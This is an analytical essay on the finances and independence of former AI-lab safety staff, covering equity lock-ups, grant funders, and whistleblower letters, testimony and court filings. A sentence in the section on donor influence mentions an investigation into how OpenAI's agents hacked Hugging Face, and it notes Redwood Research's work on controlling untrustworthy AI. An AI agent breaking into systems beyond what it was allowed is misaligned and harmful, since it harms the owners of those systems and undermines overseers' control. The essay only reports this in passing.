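### Terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, like OpenAI, asked some departing staff not to criticize it. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said that Anthropic was removing them, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that it would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's use of these terms seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's, because it was limited to certain severance agreements and nobody has shown that Anthropic threatened vested equity. McCandlish's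 promise left some doubt about whether Anthropic might enforce the terms over criticism unrelated to safety, at least against people who had already signed.

Anthropic's staff could also sell some shares before the company listed. In early 2026 they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because some employees expected a better price after a listing. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the total cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion by June 2026.

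Staff at Google DeepMind can sell their equity more easily. They receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has been public for two decades. After leaving, they can sell vested shares on any trading day, without needing an invitation to a tender offer. A former DeepMind researcher can therefore use the public share price to plan how long the money would support them.

Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to non-compete agreements that barred them from working for a rival for up to a year, while Google went on paying them. Such an agreement is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to join OpenAI, but it could give someone else a year of paid time to think and read. A person still on Google's payroll is not independent, though, and may not be free to publish.

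### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's shares had no public market before the offering. Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share, and trading began on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of the 980 million shares in the offering, existing holders sold about 24 million, or 2.4%, and the company sold the rest.

The listing made Anthropic's staff rich on paper. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each. The average is a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher owns, because early employees usually received far more shares than recent recruits.

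Most of them cannot spend it yet. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares between them on the first day of trading. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares in all, including some that the company has not yet issued, and release them in stages:

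- up to 303 million on December 15, 2026
- another 303 million on January 5, 2027
- 353 million on January 19
- 353 million on February 2
- about 1.7 billion shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026
- further batches roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, until holders can sell everything

These totals also include people who are not staff. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Someone who resigns this month to work independently may therefore need other money for several months, even if their shares are worth millions.

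The value of their shares also changes with the market price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed the next day at $88.30. If Omar had owned Anthropic shares worth $600,000 at the offering price, they would have supported him for about four years at the opening price and three years and two months at the next day's close, with no change in his work or spending.

Employees who wait to sell their shares can lose money if the price falls. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept them. MarketWatch argued that Anthropic's share price could drift down as more shares come onto the market. The release dates have been public since the listing, so the price may already reflect them.

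Once the lock-up following Anthropic's listing ends, the company cannot choose who sells shares on the stock exchange, so former employees who criticize it can sell at the same time and price as those who praise it. Former OpenAI staff will not have that protection until OpenAI lists.

### Can a shareholder be a fair critic?

Former staff who keep their shares gain when the company does well. If Omar still owns his $600,000 stake and the price falls by 10%, he loses $39,000 after tax, or almost four months of runway. That gives him a reason to hope his recommendations won't hurt his old employer.

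Omar's own essays will hardly ever take 10% off the value of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, though, so he gains almost nothing by softening them. The incentive is larger for someone who advises legislators on a law that could slow the whole industry. Bias may be the greater danger for everyone else. People who own shares in a company have a lasting reason to believe it will succeed and behave well, and they may not notice how this affects their judgement. Brundage thought his daily work with colleagues at OpenAI had biased him in much the same way.

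A reader who knows only that a critic owns shares in a lab also cannot tell whether to discount the criticism or the praise, because it can be hard to tell which would raise the value of the shares. Strict safety rules could reduce a lab's profits, or protect it from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. Warnings that AI will soon be extremely powerful may both frighten regulators and attract investors.

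Kokotajlo's answer to the suspicion was the most expensive, because he chose the freedom to criticise OpenAI when he believed it would cost him most of what his family owned. His choice is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right about the company, and few people could afford to do the same. OpenAI then changed its policy and let him keep the equity, so in principle he was left with the ordinary conflict of interest he had been ready to give up.

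Ngo sold part of his OpenAI stake and gave some of his money away. Cash from a completed sale has no reporting deadline, and nobody can take it back. But unless he has sold the rest since, he still gains if the company does well.

Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, presumably the OpenAI shares he still owned. If he keeps the pledge, he will no longer profit from a rise in OpenAI's value, which removes much of the reason to doubt his warnings. He may have to wait, though, because shareholders in a private company usually need its permission to transfer their shares, even to a charity.

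The same problem affects the people who fund AI safety research. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. They did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check what it does with the shares.

Giving shares away removes less of the conflict of interest than it seems to. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity with up to three shares for each one given. An employee who gives $100,000 of shares could therefore send $400,000 to charity, or $800,000 if the share price doubles before the gift goes through. Someone who cares about that charity, which may well work on AI safety, still has a strong reason to want Anthropic's share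 price to rise.

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares because, if AI advances quickly, the shares should rise just when safety work needs the most money. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. It is a reasonable way to manage a charitable budget, but it makes the donor's plans depend on the success of a company whose dangers the money is supposed to reduce.

Pledges to donate are also easy to change. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the headline of Canelakes's article describes the pledge as "voluntary, revocable". *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged $23 billion and that company matching gifts would add $53 billion. None of that money had reached a charity when the article appeared.

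Former staff cannot live on shares they have pledged to charity. If Omar gives away half his equity before selling the rest, the proceeds will support him for eighteen months instead of three years. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants to charities but never take the money back, so money they gave while employed cannot pay their rent after they resign.

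Selling everything is the cleanest solution, at least for shares in the company concerned. The former employee pays the tax, gives up any later gains and can then write about the company without owning part of it. But of the three labs' former staff, only those from Google DeepMind can count on being able to sell everything in December 2026.

Critics who cannot yet sell their shares can still publish which companies they hold shares in, roughly what the shares are worth and when they will be free to sell them. Coxon named the companies, but Brundage and Adler did not name theirs in their accounts of leaving.

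## Grants, fellowships and reader income

A researcher who resigns before any equity vests, or who owns shares they can't yet sell, needs another source of money. Several foundations and funds pay individuals to work on AI safety, and they publish enough information to estimate roughly how much one person could raise and how long it would take.

### Funders that pay individuals

For nine years the Long-Term Future Fund, the pool of donations that paid for Ngo's doctorate after he left DeepMind, was an obvious place to apply. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. The average grant would support Omar, the invented researcher who spends $130,000 a year, for four months. But some grantees lived on less. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on independent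 alignment research while he moved into the field from theoretical computer science. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported that the fund had approved 37% of applications over the period they covered, with a median response time of 29 days.

The fund's managers closed it in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders now made similar grants and that he and his colleagues had other work they valued more. Grants to individuals had also become a legal burden for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. A charity can usually pay another charity with little paperwork, but when it pays a person it must be able to show that the money serves a charitable purpose. An independent researcher can therefore be harder to fund than an organisation doing the same work.

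The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000. It started with about $1 million, enough for six or seven grants of $150,000, and is trying to raise more.

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence.

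Organisations receive the biggest of these grants, but Coefficient Giving also has a programme for individuals. Its *Career development and transition funding* supports graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration. Applicants write a proposal of up to 250 words and a half-page budget, and Coefficient tries to answer within six weeks. Its programme for building capacity in the field can award larger sums. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* puts the average grant from that programme at about $300,000, but the average includes organisations with several years of funding.

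The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his giving. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended grants. An individual can apply only with a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money and takes responsibility for how the person uses it. A round takes six to eight months, according to the fund, but most successful applicants first get an advance called a speculation grant, usually within a month of its approval. The researcher James Payor's advance was $210,000, slightly more than the $202,000 later recommended for him in the full round.

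Manifund is much quicker and gives much less money. It gives budgets to people it trusts, called regrantors, who can make grants without a committee. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants worth $5.1 million, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that Manifund can complete a grant in days.

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, launched a platform where several donors consider the same applications, including those from individuals. He said in *Lightcone Commons* that he expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and planned a new round every three months.

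| Funder | May an individual apply? | Size of grant | Time to decision | Recent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Usually below $150,000 | No published target at launch | About $1 million to start |
| Coefficient Giving, career programme | Yes | No fixed amount | Six weeks, as a target | Part of more than $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | With a fiscal sponsor | $202,000 to $258,000 for three named researchers | Six to eight months | $34.3 million in 2025 |
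| Manifund regrantors | Yes | About $14,000 on average | Sometimes days | $2.0 million, April 2025 to June 2026 |
| *Lightcone Commons* | Yes | Varies | About two months after each deadline | $15 million to $25 million expected in the first round |

The waiting time matters most to people with the least savings. Omar's $65,000 in savings would last six months, so he could run out of money before a Survival and Flourishing Fund round ended. He would do better to apply before resigning, but then he would have to tell potential funders, some of whom have friends at his lab, that he planned to leave.

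### Few former lab staff appear in the records

Ngo's doctoral grant, of up to $150,000, is the clearest case of a funder supporting a named person who had left a frontier lab. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes three individual researchers by name: Payor, John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000). Together they account for 2% of the money, and none is known as a former safety employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Manifund's index usually gives a project's title and the regrantor who chose it, but not the recipient's name, so it doesn't show where recipients used to work.

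Former lab staff are much easier to find as leaders of organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, including $500,000 that depended on other donors also giving. Coefficient gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, whose leader, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Coefficient has also donated to Brundage's institute.

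Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially current staff at frontier labs, "could have more impact by starting their own projects", and it created *Project Tailwind* to find founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. It may therefore advise a lab researcher who asks for a year's living costs to request more money and hire a team. This could be good advice, but someone who wanted to think alone for a year would end up managing people if they followed it.

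The career programme is not well suited to former safety staff. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study AI risk and explore careers in it. Someone who has spent years on safety at OpenAI doesn't need to make that move. The four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles came from software engineering at Microsoft, a biology start-up, chemical engineering and constitutional law. Three now work at UK AISI, the nonprofit SecureBio and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the fourth used a second grant for a doctorate at Cambridge. Coefficient chose these examples to advertise the programme, so they probably show it at its best, but they suggest that it mostly helps people enter a field where former lab staff are already well known.

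Some former staff probably do not apply for grants because they, like Ngo, have their own money. Coefficient Giving also looks for applicants who cannot find enough funding elsewhere. Its rules do not mention company shares, but a person with $600,000 of vested equity would struggle to argue that they needed a grant to do the work.

Other former staff may have received grants that aren't public. Fifty-two recipients in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report, about one in six, asked Bergal and colleagues not to publish reports on their grants, which totalled $1.41 million. The Transformative AI Fund will also include private grants in its totals but not in its database. Someone who has just left a lab and plans to criticise it has good reason to want privacy. Private gifts are even harder to trace. Ngo disclosed the gifts he made, but other donors don't have to.

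### A grant compared with a lab salary

Labs don't publish what their safety researchers earn, but American employers have to report base salaries when they sponsor foreign workers. Business Insider examined such filings in 2025 and found average base salaries of about $292,000 for 29 technical staff at OpenAI and $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic. Probably few of them worked on safety, but safety researchers have similar skills.

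The table compares four levels of funding with those salaries. The second row is a three-month grant of $32,000 from Manifund, equivalent to $128,000 a year. The third is the largest usual grant from the Transformative AI Fund, assuming it supports one person for a year.

| Funding for one person | Yearly amount | Share of OpenAI average | Share of Anthropic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, a year of alignment research in 2021 | $60,000 | 21% | 15% |
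| Manifund, career transition in 2025 | $128,000 | 44% | 33% |
| Transformative AI Fund, top of usual range | $150,000 | 51% | 39% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, middle of three researchers in 2025 | $230,000 | 79% | 59% |

A grant probably replaces between a third and half of a lab researcher's base salary. The grants in the last row are worth less to the recipient than they appear, because they support "research led by" a person and may have to cover assistants, computing and the fiscal sponsor's fee. Grant recipients also have to buy their own health insurance and support themselves during any gap between grants. The lab salaries exclude equity, which can be worth more than the salary itself.

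Independent research also compares poorly with ordinary technology jobs on pay. In 2024 the company that maintains the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant software advertised for an engineer at $250,000 to $350,000, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. A year later, two of the three researchers received less than the bottom of that range for all their work.

Most of these grants would still pay the rent. At Omar's tax rate, the $150,000 grant would leave him $97,500, enough for nine months at his current spending or a year if he cut it by a quarter. He could probably keep spending that low for a year or two, but it would be harder with children or a mortgage.

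### Writing fellowships and paying readers

Coefficient Giving asks people in its career programme to report paid work, fellowships and other grants, and may reduce the amount or length of its own grant in response. A grantee with a successful newsletter could therefore gain less than its subscribers pay.

Writing fellowships rarely replace a salary. Roots of Progress, whose fellowship Adler held, chose 43 writers from more than 400 applicants in 2026 and offers them editors and contact with other writers. Many of the fellows introduce themselves as professors, think tank analysts or other professionals, including a grantmaker at Coefficient, so they presumably write alongside paid work. The Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship received $70,000 for its entire programme through Manifund in June 2025, less than a quarter of one OpenAI salary. Non-resident fellowships at think tanks, like Brundage's,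 usually pay little or nothing.

A writer needs a large audience to live on newsletter subscriptions. Suppose Omar charges $10 a month on Substack, which keeps 10%. Card fees take roughly another 66 cents, so he gets about $100 a year from each subscriber. He needs $200,000 a year before tax to cover his spending, or about 2,000 paying subscribers. If one reader in twenty pays, he needs about 40,000 readers. Adler's newsletter was free and Brundage's had a small audience, so probably neither man lived on subscriptions.

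A writer funded by many subscribers risks less by publishing an unpopular essay than one funded by a single foundation. If 50 of Omar's 2,000 subscribers leave because they disliked an essay, he loses 2.5% of his income, while a foundation that dislikes it could end his grant. But subscribers reward frequent posts on subjects in the news, and a theorist like Ngo may have nothing to show them for months.

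Consulting and speaking can pay well by the hour, but the customers who most need a former lab researcher's knowledge tend to be AI companies and their investors, and advising them creates a new conflict of interest. Researchers can also earn money by evaluating grant applications. *Lightcone Commons* pays its evaluators 2% of the money that donors give on their advice, so an evaluator who guided $2 million in a year would earn $40,000. This is useful part-time income for someone who knows the field well, but other independent researchers might then hesitate to criticise that person's work.

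### Do donors shape what researchers say?

Transformer found that a small number of ideas can dominate the field because funders and researchers are so close, with many sharing the same few buildings. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda worked on. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. The later change of direction by Nanda's team partly supports Hendrycks's scientific criticism, but it provides little evidence about whether grantmakers caused the surge, since students had also seen striking results and wanted to work on them.

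Critics in the effective altruism and rationalist communities made more specific claims about Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy. They alleged that it avoided people who might say something controversial, refused to support right-leaning policy work and was reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop the AI companies. They also objected to friendships between its staff and Anthropic's, and to Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. They argued that it never had to tell grantees what to say, because people who misjudged its preferences received less money.

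Much of this criticism rests on impressions and second-hand reports, and some of the critics ran organisations that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund. Its defenders replied that the field had few good projects to support, and that it had funded many of the people the critics described as unwelcome. There is some public evidence of a pattern, though. Lauren Mangla, who works at the AI Futures Project, wrote on Manifund that she was giving $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, partly because it had trouble getting money from "the usual suspects".

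In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. The critics had doubted that Redwood could still get a grant, so they were wrong on at least that point. Redwood's chief scientist had also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so Coefficient was willing to support someone who examined a frontier lab's failures. Supporting equally tough scrutiny of Anthropic would be a harder test, because Coefficient's donors have invested in that company. Transformer is a smaller counterexample, because it gets most of its funding from Coefficient and still published an essay about the dangers of relying on so few donors.

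Coefficient Giving says it will keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. That is reasonable for any funder with limited staff. But applicants cannot tell whether they were rejected because their project was good but not important enough or because they were too controversial, so they may write more cautiously next time.

Parikh's account of the Long-Term Future Fund shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. He wrote that he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around the legal and reputational limits of the charity that housed the fund. OpenAI's reviewers reportedly had a similar effect on its researchers. Parikh was choosing grants, not doing research, so applicants would not have known which ideas he had stopped considering.

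Lightcone Commons tries to reduce the power of any one donor by letting several donors split the cost of a project in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million to give and another has $1 million. The first wants Lena, the invented researcher who tests models, to receive up to $100,000, and the second wants her to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first donor pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If the first donor disliked Lena's last essay and dropped out, the second could still pay the full $150,000, because no donor can block another's grant.

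The arrangement helps only if the donors really differ. Two of them, Moskovitz and Tallinn, are also the people behind Coefficient and most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The platform has also imported applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, which saves applicants work but may mean that the same few evaluators judge them everywhere. One reader of Parikh's announcement expected many grants to go to evaluators' friends and former colleagues, and thought this was inevitable in such a small field.

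### New money from the labs

Donors who are not already established in the field now have fewer places to give. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so two funds that pooled many donors' gifts are closing at about the same time. Lightcone Commons will not replace them for small donors, because it is looking for participants who are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round.

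Much larger sums may come from people who became rich at AI companies. The Transformative AI Fund cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Even the lower figure is more than 30 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, though much of the money would go to other causes. Coefficient is preparing for an increase in donations but says it is unclear how much money will arrive, or when.

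Lab employees already help decide who gets grants. Manifund's regrantors include Nanda at Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, who chose grants of $200,000 and $100,000 for the research group Forethought. Ngo directed $120,000 through the same programme. These regrantors know the research well and can recognise good projects that a general foundation would miss.

Coefficient has also begun to rely less on its founders' money. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), to over $200 million. Gifts from thousands of lab employees would widen the donor base further, and a researcher rejected by one donor could ask many others.

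But those donors would owe their wealth to the same few companies. An independent researcher who concluded that Anthropic should stop training larger models might have to raise money from people whose donations would shrink if Anthropic took the advice. They might give anyway, as some lab employees did when they donated to Brundage's auditing institute. Even with many donors, a fall in AI share prices would reduce all their gifts at once.

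Governments could offer money from outside the industry, though their programs can have industry backers too. UK AISI's Alignment Project has raised £27 million for alignment research and announced its first 60 grants. Its backers include Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as well as British and Canadian public bodies.

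## Joint letters, testimony and court filings

Former lab staff have signed joint letters and testified at hearings, and twelve of them tried to take part in a lawsuit. Signing a letter or testifying doesn't require a grant, computing power or access to a lab's models. This work leaves dated public documents, so its influence is easier to check than that of an essay by Adler or Brundage.

The best evidence of influence is a direct citation, where somebody involved in a decision names the document or the people behind it. Matching content is weaker evidence: the decision includes something the former staff had asked for, but other people may have asked for it too. If the decision only came after the document, timing is the only link. These grades rely on public records, so they miss influence through private conversations, such as one that changed a senator's mind. Somebody may also cite a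 document to support a decision they had already made.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI, whose exit contracts had become public less than three weeks earlier. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

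The signatories argued that labs know a great deal about the dangers of their own systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. Staff could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

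- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

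Companies would find the last one hardest to accept, because a single employee acting alone could decide that the other channels have failed. The signatories conceded that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process where one exists. An employee who is wrong about the danger could still publish something that helps a competitor or a thief.

OpenAI told The New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline, which it set up in the months after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The hotline meets only part of the second request, since the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and to an outside organisation. Google declined to comment.

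OpenAI had already granted most of the first request in May, before the letter appeared, so the credit belongs to Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Kelsey Piper's reporting. In October 2024, after the letter, Anthropic added a promise to its responsible scaling policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The promise matches the request, but embarrassment over OpenAI's contracts would explain it just as well as the letter would.

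In August 2024 two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers and its safety record. They cited the newspaper's report on the signatories, published the same day as the signatories' letter. So the signatories got two legislators to question the company, though a letter from legislators can't force it to change anything.

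### Did the letter shape California's whistleblower law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. The table compares it with what the signatories had asked for.

| Request in the 2024 letter | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risks, no financial retaliation | Bans contracts and retaliation that stop covered staff from reporting to authorities or inside the company |
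| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors; staff may also go to the state attorney general or federal authorities |
| Open criticism in public | Nothing specific |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Nothing specific |

SB 53, which is not in the table, is the closest match. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, which addresses a gap the signatories had complained about. But the law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't clearly protect people who have already resigned, as most of the signatories who gave their names had.

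SB 53 matches only about half of what the signatories wanted, so the textual link to the letter is weak. The law's history weakens it further. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had included whistleblower protections in an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, four months before the letter. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory, publicly supported SB 1047 that August and criticised OpenAI for opposing it, but the governor vetoed it. They may have helped sustain interest in the idea until SB 53, though they can't have given it to Wiener. A citation of the letter in the legislature's papers would be much better evidence than the resemblance.

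### William Saunders before the Senate

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. On September 17, he appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell, and David Evan Harris (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

The most alarming factual claim in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) is that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Outsiders have no way to check this, but lying to Congress is a crime, so Saunders took a bigger risk than someone making the same claim on X.

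He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that the leaders and many researchers of its Superalignment team, which Leike had co-led, had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Leike's public complaint about a shortage of computing power supports the claim about resources, as does Fortune's report that the team never received the 20% share OpenAI had promised it.

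Saunders was partly right about OpenAI's new model, o1. He said it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and OpenAI confirmed this in its safety report. He also said the system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal. But by OpenAI's account, it reached the gold-medal threshold only when it could submit 10,000 attempts per problem. It placed near the middle under contest rules.

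His forecast that somebody could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years runs until September 2027.

Saunders asked for legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after release, and an independent oversight body. He attached the Right to Warn letter to his testimony, which put it in the Senate's records. This is a direct citation of the letter, but not an independent one, because Saunders had signed it.

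The links to later bills are weaker. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders, co-sponsored it. The bill matches Saunders's testimony, but it also matches the letter and the work of several advocacy groups. Saunders deserves even less credit for proposals on oversight and testing, because he was endorsing a framework that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, had published a year earlier. Any later support for it from the two senators is therefore weak evidence of his influence.

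### Do former staff describe a company that no longer exists?

Saunders testified seven months after leaving OpenAI. The company could have fixed its access controls by then, and he would not necessarily have known. This is a serious objection to testimony from former staff, since the company can always reply that things have changed.

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time, because every company in the industry has an incentive to develop quickly. Incentives usually last longer than security flaws, so this part of his testimony stayed relevant longer. It also depended least on inside knowledge, since an economist could have made the same argument.

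The objection is weaker against the Right to Warn letter, because four of the signatories were working at OpenAI at the time, and it has almost no force when former staff testify about the past. An account of what a chief executive promised his employees in 2020 isn't out of date five years later. Twelve former OpenAI employees tried to give a court that kind of evidence.

### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

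Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise money from investors. In December 2024 it announced a restructuring plan that would have ended that control.

On April 11, 2025, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. An amicus brief lets people outside a lawsuit offer the court information or argument. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy, according to Goldman (2025). The group included Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ngo and Saunders.

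The former employees said in their brief that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff. They also said that Altman, at a company meeting in late 2020, had called the nonprofit's oversight paramount for putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit (Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025)). Some people had presumably turned down other jobs because they expected the nonprofit to stay in control. The brief, as quoted by NBC San Diego, argued that ending that control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders".

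One of them, Todor Markov, added his own, harsher declaration. He called Altman a person of low integrity who had lied to staff about the exit contracts, and said OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people.

OpenAI did not answer the allegations about Altman. It replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. It added that Anthropic had the same structure and that some of the former employees now worked there, as Markov did. The first point did not address the argument of the twelve, who wanted the nonprofit to keep the power to appoint the company's directors. A nonprofit can lose that power and still survive, and even grow rich.

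OpenAI had a better argument about money. In its later letter to California's attorney general, it wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change soon. The structure could therefore have been deterring investors by 2025, even if it had attracted staff in 2020. Anyone who thinks OpenAI must stay at the frontier to do any good will give this argument a lot of weight. The twelve would reply that there is no point in raising the money if doing so removes the safeguard.

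### The judge refused it and OpenAI quoted it

On May 1, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief. She wrote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". OpenAI had asked her to dismiss Musk's claims before trial. In deciding such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so accounts from twelve more witnesses could not help her.

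Timing may be why the court did not hear the former employees. It had accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group, while the judge was considering whether to block the restructuring immediately. That question was much closer to what the former employees wanted to discuss, but she had ruled on it by April.

Four days after the refusal, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. On May 15, it quoted the rejected brief to California's attorney general, arguing that creating a for-profit arm in 2019 had been consistent with its charity's purpose. OpenAI said that, as a group of former employees had noted, the 2019 structure was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a safeguard for the mission. This is the clearest direct citation in any of the three cases.

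### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had the power to challenge the restructuring. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, on conditions. Under these conditions, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

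The conditions include most of what the twelve had defended, but they have some weaknesses. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board may choose to give up the special shares that give the nonprofit control. It must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to lose its sole right to appoint directors. Only two members of the nonprofit's board must stay off the company's board, so the two boards can have nearly the same members.

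It is unclear how much the brief influenced OpenAI's change of plan. OpenAI reversed its plan 24 days after Lessig filed the brief, and the change matches what the brief argued for. But Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review on October 9, 2024, six months before the brief, and a coalition of nonprofits and labour leaders had petitioned her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, two days before it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and does not mention former staff.

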